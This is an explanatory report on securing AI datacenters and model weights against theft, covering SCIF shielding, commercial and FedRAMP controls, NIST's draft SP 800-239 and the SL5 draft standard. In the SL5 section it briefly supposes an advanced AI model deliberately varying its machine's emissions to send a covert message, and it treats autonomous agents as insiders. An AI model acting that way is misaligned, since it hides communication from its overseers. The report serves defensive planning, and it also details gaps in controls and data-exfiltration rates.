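**Vents and pipes.** A radio wave can't travel far down a metal tube that is much narrower than its wavelength. At 10 gigahertz the wavelength is three centimetres, so a metal honeycomb can let air in and block the signal if its cells are well under 1.5 centimetres wide and several times longer than they are wide. A military guide specification published by WBDG, an online library of building standards, lists such honeycombs alongside special fittings for pipes. A metal pipe has to make good electrical contact with the shield all the way round, or it can carry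 signals through the wall like an antenna.

**Cables.** A wire conducts signals through any hole, so running one through a honeycomb defeats the honeycomb's shielding. Every power line needs a filter that lets the supply current in and blocks higher frequencies. The NSA requires these filters to reduce signals by 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. During a ten-hour test at full load, the filter's case may not get more than 25 degrees Celsius hotter than the room.

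### Compliance, cost and construction time

There is little public evidence on how well agencies follow these rules. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gave intelligence agencies until June 2026 to estimate the cost of making their SCIFs comply with ICD 705. Congress evidently thought some SCIFs still didn't comply, 16 years after the directive took effect. The estimates go to congressional committees, so the public may never see them.

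The same law calls for a plan for a single system to track accreditations across the agencies, partly to reduce duplicated work and partly to let contractors check the progress of their own applications. These provisions suggest that the process is slow, but they don't show how slow. Reliable public figures on building time and price are also scarce, and both would vary widely between a plasterboard room in a guarded building and a fully shielded room. A company that starts building before it has a sponsor and an approved plan risks having to tear out finished walls.

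Banned devices get in despite the rules. The Department of Energy's *Controlled Articles* (2025), a notice about the department's security areas in general, attributes this to ignorance of what a device can do, poor training and sometimes deliberate disregard. The first explanation is the most plausible, since many people don't know which of their belongings contain a microphone or a transmitter. The notice's examples of restricted devices include wireless keyboards, smartwatches and some medical devices.

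In June 2023, two months after the arrest of Jack Teixeira, the defense secretary told the military to plan for systems that detect electronic devices in its SCIFs. Military Embedded Systems' *New security standards for electronic device detection* (2024) gives September 2024 as the deadline for this planning, but that doesn't show how many SCIFs now have working detectors.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's TEMPEST programme in 1986. Jaikaran and Benson found no sign that the GAO had evaluated how well the countermeasures worked, and no later review of any agency's programme. They also found no uniform policy across the government. Congresswoman Shontel Brown and Wyden have asked for a new investigation, according to Brown's office. Until there is one, a lab that pays for government-style shielding can test how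 much signal it blocks, but can't learn from public records how often such shielding has stopped a spy.

### What does not carry over to a large datacenter

Labs could apply many of the SCIF rules directly to meeting rooms and to offices where researchers discuss secret methods. Server halls, however, are too loud for conversation, so soundproofing is mostly unnecessary, and their size makes shielding much harder.

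The NSA specification requires at least one test position for every 180 square feet of surface, with readings at 13 combinations of field type and frequency. A room five metres by four and three metres high would need about six test positions. A hall 100 metres by 50 and six metres high would need about 700 positions and more than 9,000 readings, plus tests around every door, duct and filter. A technician might have to repeat some of these tests whenever the operator ran a new pipe or cable through the wall.

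Power is another difficulty. The specification allows a filter to lower the voltage by up to 2 per cent, which could waste up to a megawatt as heat on a 50-megawatt supply. Nearly all the electricity that reaches the servers also turns into heat. Fans would have to push about 55 cubic metres of air per second through honeycomb vents to remove one megawatt, if the air warms by 15 degrees. Water that warms by 10 degrees can remove the same heat at 24 litres per second, so liquid cooling suits a shielded hall much better, although every pipe still needs a proper fitting.

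Constant repairs are harder to reconcile with the rules than heat is. Each repair can require opening doors and bringing in new parts and a maintenance laptop with USB ports. An accrediting official can assess a visitor's tablet before a meeting, but a lab can't wait days for approval while thousands of accelerators sit idle. The lab would need to keep approved laptops, tools and spare parts ready inside the protected area.

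The SCIF rules also depend on staff being able to put secrets away. Before a visitor enters the most restricted kind of compartmented area, staff must lock up everything the visitor isn't cleared to see, and someone must watch the visitor throughout. A lab can't lock up the weights on a working server without stopping the service. When the server needs a repair, the lab has to either move the work to other machines and clear the server's memory first, or rely on a trained escort. The SL5 draft standard is an attempt to adapt the government's rules to these conditions.

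## Commercial datacenter standards and the NIST draft for AI

The US government won't accredit a lab's server hall as a SCIF unless an agency sponsors it, but the lab can ask its datacenter operator for commercial certificates. Most large operators have several. These certificates give some independent evidence that an operator controls entry, logs visitors and wipes old drives. They are weaker evidence that it could stop a spy. Some mainly measure how reliably a site stays online.

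### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001, TIA-942 and EN 50600

SOC 2 is a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and a company can add other subjects, such as availability or confidentiality. The criteria are broad. For example, a company must restrict physical access to its datacenters and backups to authorised people, but it chooses the locks and procedures itself. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers how well they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

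A company can leave its suppliers' controls out of its SOC 2 report. A lab in a rented datacenter could therefore have a clean report that doesn't cover the guards and technicians around its servers. Its customers would also have to read the datacenter operator's report.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for running a security programme. An organisation assesses its own risks and chooses controls to address them, and an outside certifier checks the programme. The standard lists 93 controls, 14 of them physical, and an organisation can leave one out if it justifies the decision. The more specific companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002, advises against unsupervised work in secure areas, suggests restricting phones and cameras there, and mentions leaks through electromagnetic emissions. Certification doesn't depend on following this advice, but a lab could copy it into a contract with a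 landlord.

A certificate also covers only the services and sites it names. Google's cloud business already had ISO/IEC 27001 certification and SOC 2 reports when Linwei Ding copied 14,000 pages of the company's documents. The auditors were mainly checking the services Google sells, not every document on its internal network, so the theft doesn't show that they did a bad job.

TIA-942, the Telecommunications Industry Association's standard for datacenter buildings, rates sites from 1 to 4, largely by how well they would stay online. At level 3, staff can maintain the power and cooling without shutting down any computers, and a level 4 site should also survive a single fault anywhere in those systems. Higher ratings also require better access control and cameras, but a high rating is mostly a sign of reliability. TIA's *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards* promotes TIA-942 for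 AI datacenters alongside SCS 9001, its supply-chain security standard.

The European standard EN 50600 covers datacenter design, power, security, cooling and sustainability, according to the British standards body BSI (2025), and has an international counterpart in the ISO 22237 series. It grades availability and protection separately, so a site can have the top class for availability and a modest one for protection, and a lab should ask for both ratings. The four protection classes range from areas open to the public to areas that only named staff with a specific need may enter without an escort.

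Reliability and secrecy sometimes conflict. A second backup site makes a company less likely to lose its data but gives a thief another place to steal it. Letting every technician on shift open every rack speeds up repairs but exposes more servers. A lab may also need less reliability for training than a bank needs for payments, because a training run can restart from its last checkpoint. The lab might therefore accept a lower availability rating for a training site and spend the savings on guards and inspections.

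### What an auditor's sample can find

Auditors often test a control by checking a sample of records, which can reveal widespread carelessness but is likely to miss a single theft. Suppose a datacenter replaces 1,000 drives in a year and the auditor checks the paperwork for 25 of them. If staff skipped the paperwork for a fifth of the drives, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of these. If a thief took one drive, the chance of it being in the sample would be 2.5 per cent, and even then its paperwork might look perfect.

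In their NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson similarly criticize traditional audits for relying on "point-in-time snapshots" when AI systems change constantly. They want automated logs of every contact with the data. Such logs wouldn't record someone putting a device into a memory slot unless a sensor detected it.

The only way to find out whether a determined intruder could get in is to have someone try. RAND expects such tests from SL3 upwards, and some operators already hire people to do them. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, includes attempts to get past a building's entrances, but none of NIST's standard selections from the catalogue requires them. Keeping testers out is still limited evidence of security, because they usually have a few weeks and can't bribe or threaten the staff, whereas an OC4 team has a year and can do both.

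The security industry's guidance is still general. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) sets out 12 principles, but no tests for them, as a basis for more detailed advice later. One is that security should cause no more inconvenience than the risk justifies. Another, more useful for labs in shared buildings, is that security staff should help choose a site before the company buys land or signs a lease, and should consider its present and future neighbours.

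### The physical controls in SP 800-53 and FedRAMP High

SP 800-53 is much more detailed than the SOC 2 criteria, though many of its controls leave blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to review the list of people with access. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* selects baseline sets of controls for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. Organisations can adapt these baselines to a particular kind of system with an overlay, a set of additions and changes.

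FedRAMP, the US government programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, uses the same three levels. In 2026 it renamed Low, Moderate and High as Classes B, C and D, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Class A is transitional, for companies that plan to reach a higher class. FedScoop reports that the new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, though the older certification route stays open until June.

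FedRAMP's *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)* lists all 51 physical controls in the catalogue and marks 26 of them for Class D, formerly High. Twelve of the 26 deal with power, emergency lighting, fire, temperature or water. NIST's high baseline has 25 controls, according to grokify's *PE*, a copy of the NIST text. FedRAMP's additional control is an alarm for changes in temperature or similar conditions that could harm people or equipment.

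The other Class D controls are useful against ordinary intruders. The operator keeps a list of people allowed in, checks them at the door, logs visitors, and uses alarms and surveillance equipment. People also need separate permission to reach the system itself. But several controls that would help against the attacks on AI servers are in the catalogue but not in any FedRAMP class.

| Control that no FedRAMP class requires | Threat it would address |
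|---|---|
| Checks at the perimeter for data or parts leaving | A portable drive with a copy of the weights |
| Guards at chosen entrances day and night | A break-in when the site is nearly empty |
| Lockable casings for equipment | A device in a memory slot |
| Technology that detects or prevents tampering | A device in a memory slot, or altered hardware |
| Protection against electromagnetic leakage | An antenna or probe near a chip |
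| Tracking the location of equipment | A drive that disappears on its way to the shredder |

A Class D certificate alone doesn't show whether a site has guards at night, because an operator can adopt any of these controls voluntarily. The catalogue also has a control for following national rules on emissions, which CSF Tools' *PE-19(1): National Emissions Policies and Procedures* lists as outside every NIST baseline. The control's title used to include the word TEMPEST.

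None of the 51 physical controls mentions phones or watches, but FedRAMP's *Media Protection (MP)* does cover USB drives. Every class from B to D forbids portable storage devices with no identifiable owner, which would include a drive found in a car park. Class D also requires the operator to wipe portable drives before connecting them, in circumstances the operator defines.

Under FedRAMP's new approach, providers largely define and justify their own security methods, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. Two Class D providers could therefore protect their server halls quite differently, and a lab would have to read each one's explanation.

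For AI systems in general, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends using guards and biometric checks, and keeping camera footage and access logs for 90 days. Ninety days would have been long enough in Ding's case, where investigators wanted footage less than two months old. It would have been too short for the Japanese army, which discovered its infected USB drives about ten months after first using them. An attacker who copies a server's attestation key can also wait more than 90 days before using it.

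### Draft SP 800-239

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, is NIST's first step towards security guidelines for AI datacenters. It responds to a call in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for new technical standards. The draft compares AI datacenters with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has an overlay, and looks for threats that the supercomputer guidance might not cover.

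The NIST draft's reference architecture has computing, storage, access and management zones. The access zone is a network gateway rather than a physical entrance. An "AI gateway" in this zone receives and filters users' requests, limits their number and sends them to suitable servers. Other machines move large files in and out. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that some high-security sites could limit the rate of these transfers. A lab could apply RAND's caps on outgoing data to the same transfers.

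The management zone connects to the servers' baseboard management controllers through a separate network. Because these controllers can change firmware, an attacker who gets into that network may be able to alter many servers without entering the data hall.

The draft treats malicious firmware as one of the most serious threats. It can survive when staff reinstall the operating system or replace a disk. A customer who rents a whole physical server may get enough access to install it, and it could then affect the next customer. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust, a protected component that checks software before the machine runs it.

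Tenants who share accelerators create other risks. If the operator doesn't clear a chip's memory after one job, the next customer may be able to read the leftover data. Customers could also slow down each other's work or deliberately cause power and heat problems. The draft describes mutual distrust among three parties: users worry about their data, model owners about their weights, and operators about malicious code. Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing partly because, they say, it isolates data from the datacenter's operator, but TEE.fail showed that an operator who can open the server and control its software can break that isolation.

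Guo and Tomlinson count employees, contractors and administrators as insiders, along with AI agents that act autonomously inside the datacenter. They recommend that a person approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. The draft has no rules for vetting staff, escorting visitors or carrying phones. It leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and operating staff, which a related NIST initiative is meant to cover. It discusses threats from tampered hardware and insiders only as they affect the computing environment.

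NIST published this initial public draft by Guo and Tomlinson on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. No final version had appeared by early December. Even the final version would be voluntary and would mainly serve as a basis for later guidelines. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that other NIST publications, such as SP 800-53, have become conditions of government contracts, so operators have reason to take the draft seriously now.

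### The Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares existing standards with the needs of frontier training. It covers ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, the Cloud Security Alliance's control matrices and four NIST documents: the Cybersecurity Framework, the AI Risk Management Framework, SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, a standard for contractors that handle sensitive government information. For each, it considers where assumptions about a datacenter's design, its security checkpoints and what its operator can monitor are no longer true for AI.

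The analysis assumes that one company owns the whole datacenter and uses all of it for training. It therefore leaves out neighbouring tenants and the inference servers that many labs rent. It is also based on a comparison of documents, without site inspections. Its main finding is that the standards work well for the environments they were written for but were not designed for AI training.

The foundation finds that datacenter standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions outside classified settings. FedRAMP's selections support this, since even Class D omits emissions controls. The missing exit checks are a bigger problem for weights, though, because no experiment has recovered a frontier model's weights from emissions.

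Monitoring is harder to fix. Conventional security tools inspect traffic at the few points where it enters or leaves a network, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between accelerators. A single accelerator's network port commonly runs at 400 gigabits per second, fast enough to transfer a full copy of Kimi K3 in about half a minute. The foundation warns that ordinary monitoring may not work at such volumes, and that accelerator networks have no suitable inspection points. A lab can still closely monitor traffic leaving the cluster, because far less data needs to leave it.

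A false alarm can also be expensive. If accelerators cost $2 an hour each, stopping a run on 50,000 of them for a day would waste $2.4 million. The foundation notes that this cost complicates decisions about containing an attack. It recommends preparing for AI-specific incidents, such as stolen weights or altered checkpoints, so that staff don't have to work out a response during one.

Until a dedicated standard exists, the foundation advises labs to start with NIST's high baseline and add an overlay for AI, an approach the SL5 draft standard also takes. The overlay would have to add emissions and exit checks from the wider catalogue, because the high baseline includes neither. The foundation also wants labs to protect checkpoint storage as strictly as their most privileged systems.

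### Building-control systems

Operational technology is the computers that control physical equipment. In a datacenter they run the pumps, chillers and generators, and often the door locks and alarms. An attacker who controls them could overheat the servers or let an accomplice in. In 2013 Google's Sydney office was running out-of-date building-control software, and researchers at the security firm Cylance obtained the administrator's password. Google said this would only have let them control heating and air conditioning, but in a datacenter that could be enough to stop a training run.

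Operators of liquid-cooled servers have little time to react if cooling stops. A rack that draws 130 kilowatts gives off enough heat to warm 100 litres of water by 20 degrees in just over a minute, if none of the heat escapes. Accelerators normally slow down or switch off before the heat damages them, so an attack on the cooling would probably interrupt the work without ruining the chips.

The foundation considers these systems a more important target when the attacker is a state, and SP 800-239 leaves them to separate work. In September 2026 NIST also released a draft update of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), which adds material on building automation and expands the coverage of monitoring control networks. Comments closed on 30 November. The guide is general, covering everything from water systems to freight railways, so an AI datacenter would still have to adapt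 it.

The temperature alarm in FedRAMP Class D would help only if an attacker couldn't falsify its readings, the way Stuxnet falsified readings from the centrifuges at Natanz. To prevent this, a lab could install separate thermometers that don't depend on the cooling system's computers. It could also keep door locks on a different network from the cooling pumps and let maintenance companies connect remotely only during agreed repairs.

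### Replacing one failed drive

Suppose a 15-terabyte drive holding an unencrypted copy of the weights fails in an inference server, and a technician from an outside company comes to replace it. The drive's control electronics are broken, so nobody can wipe it normally, but its memory chips still work and a specialist might be able to read them.

| Standard | At the door | At the rack | At disposal |
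|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Authorised access, under the company's own rules | Whatever controls the company has listed | Data unrecoverable before the drive leaves protection |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Entry controls for secure areas | Proper maintenance and rules for work in secure areas | A check that sensitive data are gone |
| TIA-942 | Access control and cameras that suit the rating | Mostly power and cooling repairs without downtime | Nothing specific |
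| EN 50600 | An escort for anyone not authorised for that class of area | The same escort rule | Little detail |
| FedRAMP Class D | A place on the access list, or entry as a logged visitor | Separate permission, checked tools, and supervision if the technician lacks authorisation | Wiping or destruction, with a verified record |
| Draft SP 800-239 | Out of scope | Firmware protection, but no rules for technicians | Nothing specific |

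FedRAMP Class D is the strictest of these. FedRAMP covers repairs in a separate family of controls, *Maintenance (MA)*. The operator must keep a list of authorised maintenance staff or companies and appoint someone competent to supervise anyone without the right permission, according to Cloudaware's *MA-5 Maintenance Personnel (L)(M)(H)*. Staff must also inspect the technician's tools for improper changes, according to The Art of Service's *FedRAMP High MA-3(1): Maintenance Tools*. This inspection could expose a tampered maintenance laptop if the inspector knows what to look for.

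If the technician lacks the necessary clearance or access approval, the operator must first clear the server's memory, then remove or disconnect its storage and secure that storage. If this is impossible, the operator must use other safeguards. FedRAMP requires only the escort at Class C. Clearing one inference server is manageable because other machines can take over its requests. In a large training cluster with daily failures, an operator would probably find it easier to authorise its regular technicians, who could then also work without an escort.

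According to UpGuard's *MP-6*, disposal usually means wiping the drive, erasing its decryption key, or destroying the drive. Only destruction will work for this drive, and it has to be thorough because a shredder designed for magnetic disks can leave whole memory chips intact, and a single chip can hold a terabyte. The operator also has to refuse if the manufacturer wants the broken drive back under warranty. If the lab had encrypted the drive from the start and kept the key elsewhere, it could have erased the key instead.

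FedRAMP Classes B to D all require the operator to make the data unreadable, but only Class D requires it to track and verify the disposal and test the equipment. grokify's *MP*, which reproduces NIST's guidance, lists details the record should include, such as the type of drive, the method, the date and who checked the result, but not a serial number. An authorised technician could therefore keep the drive with the weights and hand over another broken one of the same type, and the paperwork would look correct.

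A lab can close this gap by recording the serial number when the drive leaves the server and matching it at the shredder. The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *Maintenance Standard* already requires repair records to name the technician, any escort and the parts removed, so adding the number would take little effort. A second person should watch the drive from the rack to the shredder, and guards should search technicians when they leave. The SP 800-53 catalogue includes exit checks and a two-person rule for wiping drives, but no FedRAMP class requires either.

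## The SL5 draft standard for AI datacenters

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of a standard for datacenters that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. The standard is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues drew on about 100 technical specialists from frontier labs, government and companies that run shared datacenters. They thank OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but note that these people don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

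The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding they need it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the group's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that if labs continue on their present path, they will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It leaves out the armed guards on RAND's SL5 list, probably because a lab could hire them in months.

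Thiergart and colleagues assume the attacker is RAND's OC5, a state operation with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. They wrote the draft mainly for a lab whose models can do nearly all of its AI research, and they expect such a lab to earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access. The draft therefore puts those models on an air-gapped network, the SL5 Network, which the public can't reach. Each lab decides which of its models are dangerous or valuable enough to need this protection, so a lab could avoid the expense by setting its threshold high.

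The standard was still at version 0.1 after an update on 4 June 2026, according to *About* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), and no later version had appeared by early December. Thiergart presented the draft and RAND presented a standard for SL3 at a July workshop on AI datacenter security, according to the agenda from NIST (2026). No pilot site has been publicly named, but the team is building mock SL5 datacenters with frontier labs, according to *Guy*, a profile of one of the draft's authors by the research programme MATS.

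### From the fence to the rack

Suppose an engineer from a chip maker comes to replace a broken accelerator in an SL5 datacenter. Thiergart and colleagues want layers of protection outside the sensitive area, such as a fence and a building with its own access controls, so that guards are more likely to notice an intruder early. After passing through these, the engineer might first enter a Black Zone, where no computer has a network path to protected models or secrets. This would be a sensible place for reception and lockers for visitors' phones, watches and laptops.

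The models are in a Red Zone, which follows the rules for SCIFs. The engineer enters through a vestibule with two interlocking doors. Entry requires at least two forms of identification, and sensors detect whether a second person is inside the vestibule. These checks stop anyone from slipping in behind an employee or using a borrowed badge.

The walls are sealed and soundproofed like those of a SCIF, and motion detectors guard against break-ins. The draft allows windows only where safety codes require them. Its escort and two-person rules apply throughout the visit, making it harder for a visitor to plant a device or an insider to act alone.

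The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment from Red Zones. A phone could otherwise record screens and conversations, or receive data from an infected computer. The site's own equipment must use only wired connections, with any wireless parts removed or disabled so malware can't transmit through them.

The draft's ban on wireless and recording devices doesn't cover ordinary USB drives. Restrictions on those would have to come from the government baselines that later versions will build on. Unlike the US intelligence agencies' rules, the draft has no exception for hearing aids and other medical devices, so a lab that applied the ban literally could violate disability law.

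The engineer is going to the Weight Enclave, the isolated part of the network whose machines can read the weights directly. Only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. These rules are meant to stop a hacker or a researcher from running a program that copies the weights.

The SL5 draft requires a hardened conduit with alarms for any cable that carries data from the enclave to a nearby building, even if the data is encrypted, to stop anyone from tapping the cable. SCIF rules require such a conduit only for unencrypted traffic. The conduit would help if an attacker had found a flaw in the encryption or stolen a key. Traffic between distant sites on the SL5 Network passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

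The broken accelerator is in a shielded rack that must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels. The room has its own shielding, so the rack is a second barrier against a spy with an antenna. Thiergart and colleagues also want to prevent an advanced AI model from deliberately varying a machine's emissions to send a message. Opening the rack for a repair removes its protection, but the room's shielding still works as long as its doors are shut.

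A replacement part could also be a threat, since someone might have altered it in the factory or on the way. The lab has to inspect critical hardware before use, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. It also checks the security features of a sample of accelerators, which should expose a faulty design but could easily miss one altered chip. The draft also asks for tamper-resistant accelerators, which might erase their data when they detect an attack, but the authors don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time.

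### The limit on outbound data

People and AI agents elsewhere on the SL5 Network need answers from the models in the Weight Enclave, so the enclave can't be completely sealed. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware on the connection to cap how fast data can leave. A hacker who took over the enclave's computers could switch off a limit in their software, but a separate physical device would still enforce the cap, even if nobody noticed the theft.

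The draft does not specify a number for the bandwidth limit, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the attacker a lab expects. At 1 megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to transfer. This would use the whole connection, and the lab's researchers would notice that they had stopped receiving answers. A thief who used only a tenth of the capacity to avoid attention would need two and a half years. The thief would then still have to get the data out of an air-gapped network.

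Even so, 93 days may be too short. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a policy paper, puts China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the US frontier. A Chinese lab that received stolen weights after three months would still gain four or five months. RAND's suggested cap of 50 gigabytes a month, an average of about 0.15 megabits per second, is stricter and would stretch the same theft to 20 months.

A lower limit also restricts legitimate work more. If a token takes up four bytes, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second. That is enough for about 600 AI agents writing 50 tokens per second each, but a lab that had automated its research might want to run many thousands. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. The strongest model could also write only the plan for an experiment and leave weaker models outside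 to carry it out. Systems that need large amounts of the model's output could move into the enclave, where stricter software rules would apply to them.

The cap has no effect on a portable drive. Someone who managed to connect one inside the enclave could copy the weights within minutes and carry them out. The two-person rule is the main obstacle, and version 0.1 doesn't require guards to search people on the way out. The draft also creates a need for such drives, because transfers too big for the cap have to travel on encrypted physical media. A thief who stole one of those encrypted drives would also need the key to read it.

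Small files are another weakness. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the protected model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave, and say that a lab needs other controls where this isn't true. At 1 megabit per second, a thief could extract a model with a billion four-bit weights in 67 minutes, and keys or research ideas in a fraction of a second. A large model is also easier to steal if several sites hold copies. If four enclaves held the same one-terabyte model, a thief could take a different quarter from each and have all of it in 23 days.

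### What the authors leave open

The US government decides whether a room qualifies as a SCIF, but under the SL5 draft a lab's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve its Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-accreditation provides meaningful assurance. There is good reason to doubt it, because an officer who refused approval might delay a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars to their employer. An outside inspector would be more independent, but the lab would have to let another person into its most sensitive area.

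The SL5 draft standard leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding. A rack rated at 60 decibels would still cut a signal's power by a factor of a million, and would probably be cheaper and easier to maintain. In public experiments, an antenna a metre from an unshielded GPU picked up only traces of its weights, which suggests that a weaker rack inside a shielded room could be enough. The argument for the full rating is that the standard assumes an attacker years ahead of public research.

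The Weight Enclave might need its own rack, room or building. Separate racks are the cheapest option, but technicians who maintain less sensitive machines would work within reach of the enclave. A separate building would keep them away, though it would need its own entrances and escorts.

Red Zones may also share power, cooling or fire suppression, and the draft doesn't yet specify how far to isolate these systems from each other. A saboteur who reached a shared cooling plant could stop work in several zones without entering any of them. Duplicating the plant would reduce this risk but add equipment for contractors to maintain.

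Training across several sites is the hardest of these questions. The draft requires each enclave to be in a single facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves, but computers training one model together must constantly exchange updates. An uncompressed update contains one number for every weight. At 16 bits per number, an update for a model the size of Kimi K3 would be 5.6 terabytes, and sending it across the boundary at 1 megabit per second would take 17 months.

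A courier carrying the update on drives once a day would move data about 500 times faster than that. Thiergart and colleagues mention such daily exchanges as a speculative way to do reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. Ordinary training exchanges updates after every step, so training with one delivery a day would need a very different method. They concede that the rule may make training across sites infeasible. They would reconsider it if someone showed that long-distance links could be secured against a state, but they doubt that even several encryption devices in series would be enough.

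Training data, code and documents from outside also have to wait in a separate staging area until software checks them for attacks on AI models, such as poisoned training examples. People review at least some of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. A file that staff had approved could therefore sabotage the research even if an air gap kept spies from contacting the network.

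### Can anyone keep a working file from a state?

Sceptics doubt that any set of rules could protect model weights in daily use from a determined state for years. Machines have to read the weights, and people have to maintain those machines. A state can try bribery, altered parts and undiscovered software flaws at the same time, and only one attempt has to work. Sceptics also expect companies to resist the isolation requirements, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. This could happen through reduced shielding or self-accreditation, both of which are still open questions in the draft.

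Supporters reply that the aim was always a high chance that an attack fails over a set period, rather than perfect protection. An example is an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a state's top-priority operation doesn't get the weights within two years. By then a copy would normally have lost much of its value, because rivals would have caught up. Thiergart argued in 2025 that labs could at least make attacks much more expensive.

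The reply addresses the claim that SL5 is pointless unless it is perfect, but not the sceptics' view that even 80 per cent is out of reach. Nobody has tested that figure, and achieving it would still leave considerable risk. If three states made independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 27 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance each, it would be 49 per cent.

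A datacenter that does less is easier to defend. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer, who works at RAND, and Young (2026) started with the losses that a site has to prevent, then removed every step and feature it could do without. Their design has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and strict limits on what anyone brings in. Users have to accept delays and downtime. Comer and Young see limited benefit in adding controls to a general-purpose datacenter. This is a serious challenge to the SL5 draft, which tries to protect a busy research network, although the draft's Weight Enclave is a step towards their approach.

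Such restrictions suit running a finished model better than research, because the software changes less often. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that dedicated inference sites able to protect models from advanced states can be built today with proven technologies. These sites would divide the system into strictly separate parts, connected by devices that let data pass in only one direction. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Its newer conclusion is more optimistic but covers only inference.

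Size alone may not prevent a datacenter from following the SCIF rules. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), a US government laboratory, is planning a computing facility of about 329,000 square feet that will follow them, with two data halls and a three-storey building for staff. If it is built, it will show that builders can apply the rules at datacenter scale, though the SL5 draft's shielded racks and outbound limit go further than the SCIF rules.

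### Sella Nevo's case for government help

Sella Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that labs won't build such sites without the government. First, a lab bears only part of the harm if someone compromises its models. For example, if a foreign state planted a backdoor to use in a future war, the lab's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. Second, a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

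Nevo wants the White House to coordinate a national programme lasting two to three years. For buildings, it would have three stages:

1. The Defense Department, the Energy Department and the government's AI standards centre would study whether an SL5 datacenter is feasible and whether existing sites could be converted.
2. The Defense Department or the Energy Department would support small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. These would test equipment, train staff and serve government users.
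3. Government and industry would build full-scale sites. The government would own them and run them through public-private partnerships, like the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The pilot sites could also house a model that is found to be dangerous only after training. Moving it there would protect it from later theft, but a spy might already have copied it from the less secure datacenter where it was trained.

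The programme would also come close to a real test of the SL5 standard. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems using unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. Some of the attackers would start with an employee's login. These agencies can imitate a state attacker more closely than commercial testers can.

Nevo's first argument is strong, because similar reasoning justifies government protection of other infrastructure whose failure would hurt the public. The second supports common rules better than it supports public ownership, since a rule that applied to every lab would remove the disadvantage of going first. But in a study of governance options based partly on seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation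 and shut out small firms. Government ownership would give officials physical control of the models, which is a drawback for anyone who worries about misuse by the state.

Thiergart prefers incentives, and in a 2025 talk suggested cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations for labs that reach a given security level. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) support a larger government role, and argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government should treat the labs' security as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision.

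### Cost and lost research time

No public estimate covers the cost of meeting the whole draft. Nevo expects full-scale government sites to cost tens of billions of dollars, but the largest ordinary AI datacenters already cost that much, so it is hard to tell from this figure how much security adds to the cost. IAPS wants government and industry to run a small secure inference pilot, partly to find out what advanced security measures cost.

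Labs can make some preparations without slowing research much. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short online post for labs' security chiefs, suggests laying extra network cables before anyone needs them. A lab could also record, with employees' consent, which websites they use, to learn what an air gap would disrupt. Both steps would help a lab to switch within six months.

The loss of research speed is harder to estimate, and nobody has published a figure for it. Thiergart said that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry and that leading engineers don't want to move to the desert to work beside a datacenter. The draft partly solves the second problem by letting a remote office, such as one in San Francisco, join the SL5 Network. But the rooms with access would have to be Red Zones, with the same vestibules, escorts and ban on phones.

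Researchers could still try new code quickly on the wider SL5 Network, in confined environments with limited privileges. The delays would be worse for researchers who study a model's internal workings, because they need direct access to the weights. Someone who now tries ten small changes in an afternoon might have to submit each one for testing and signing before it could run.

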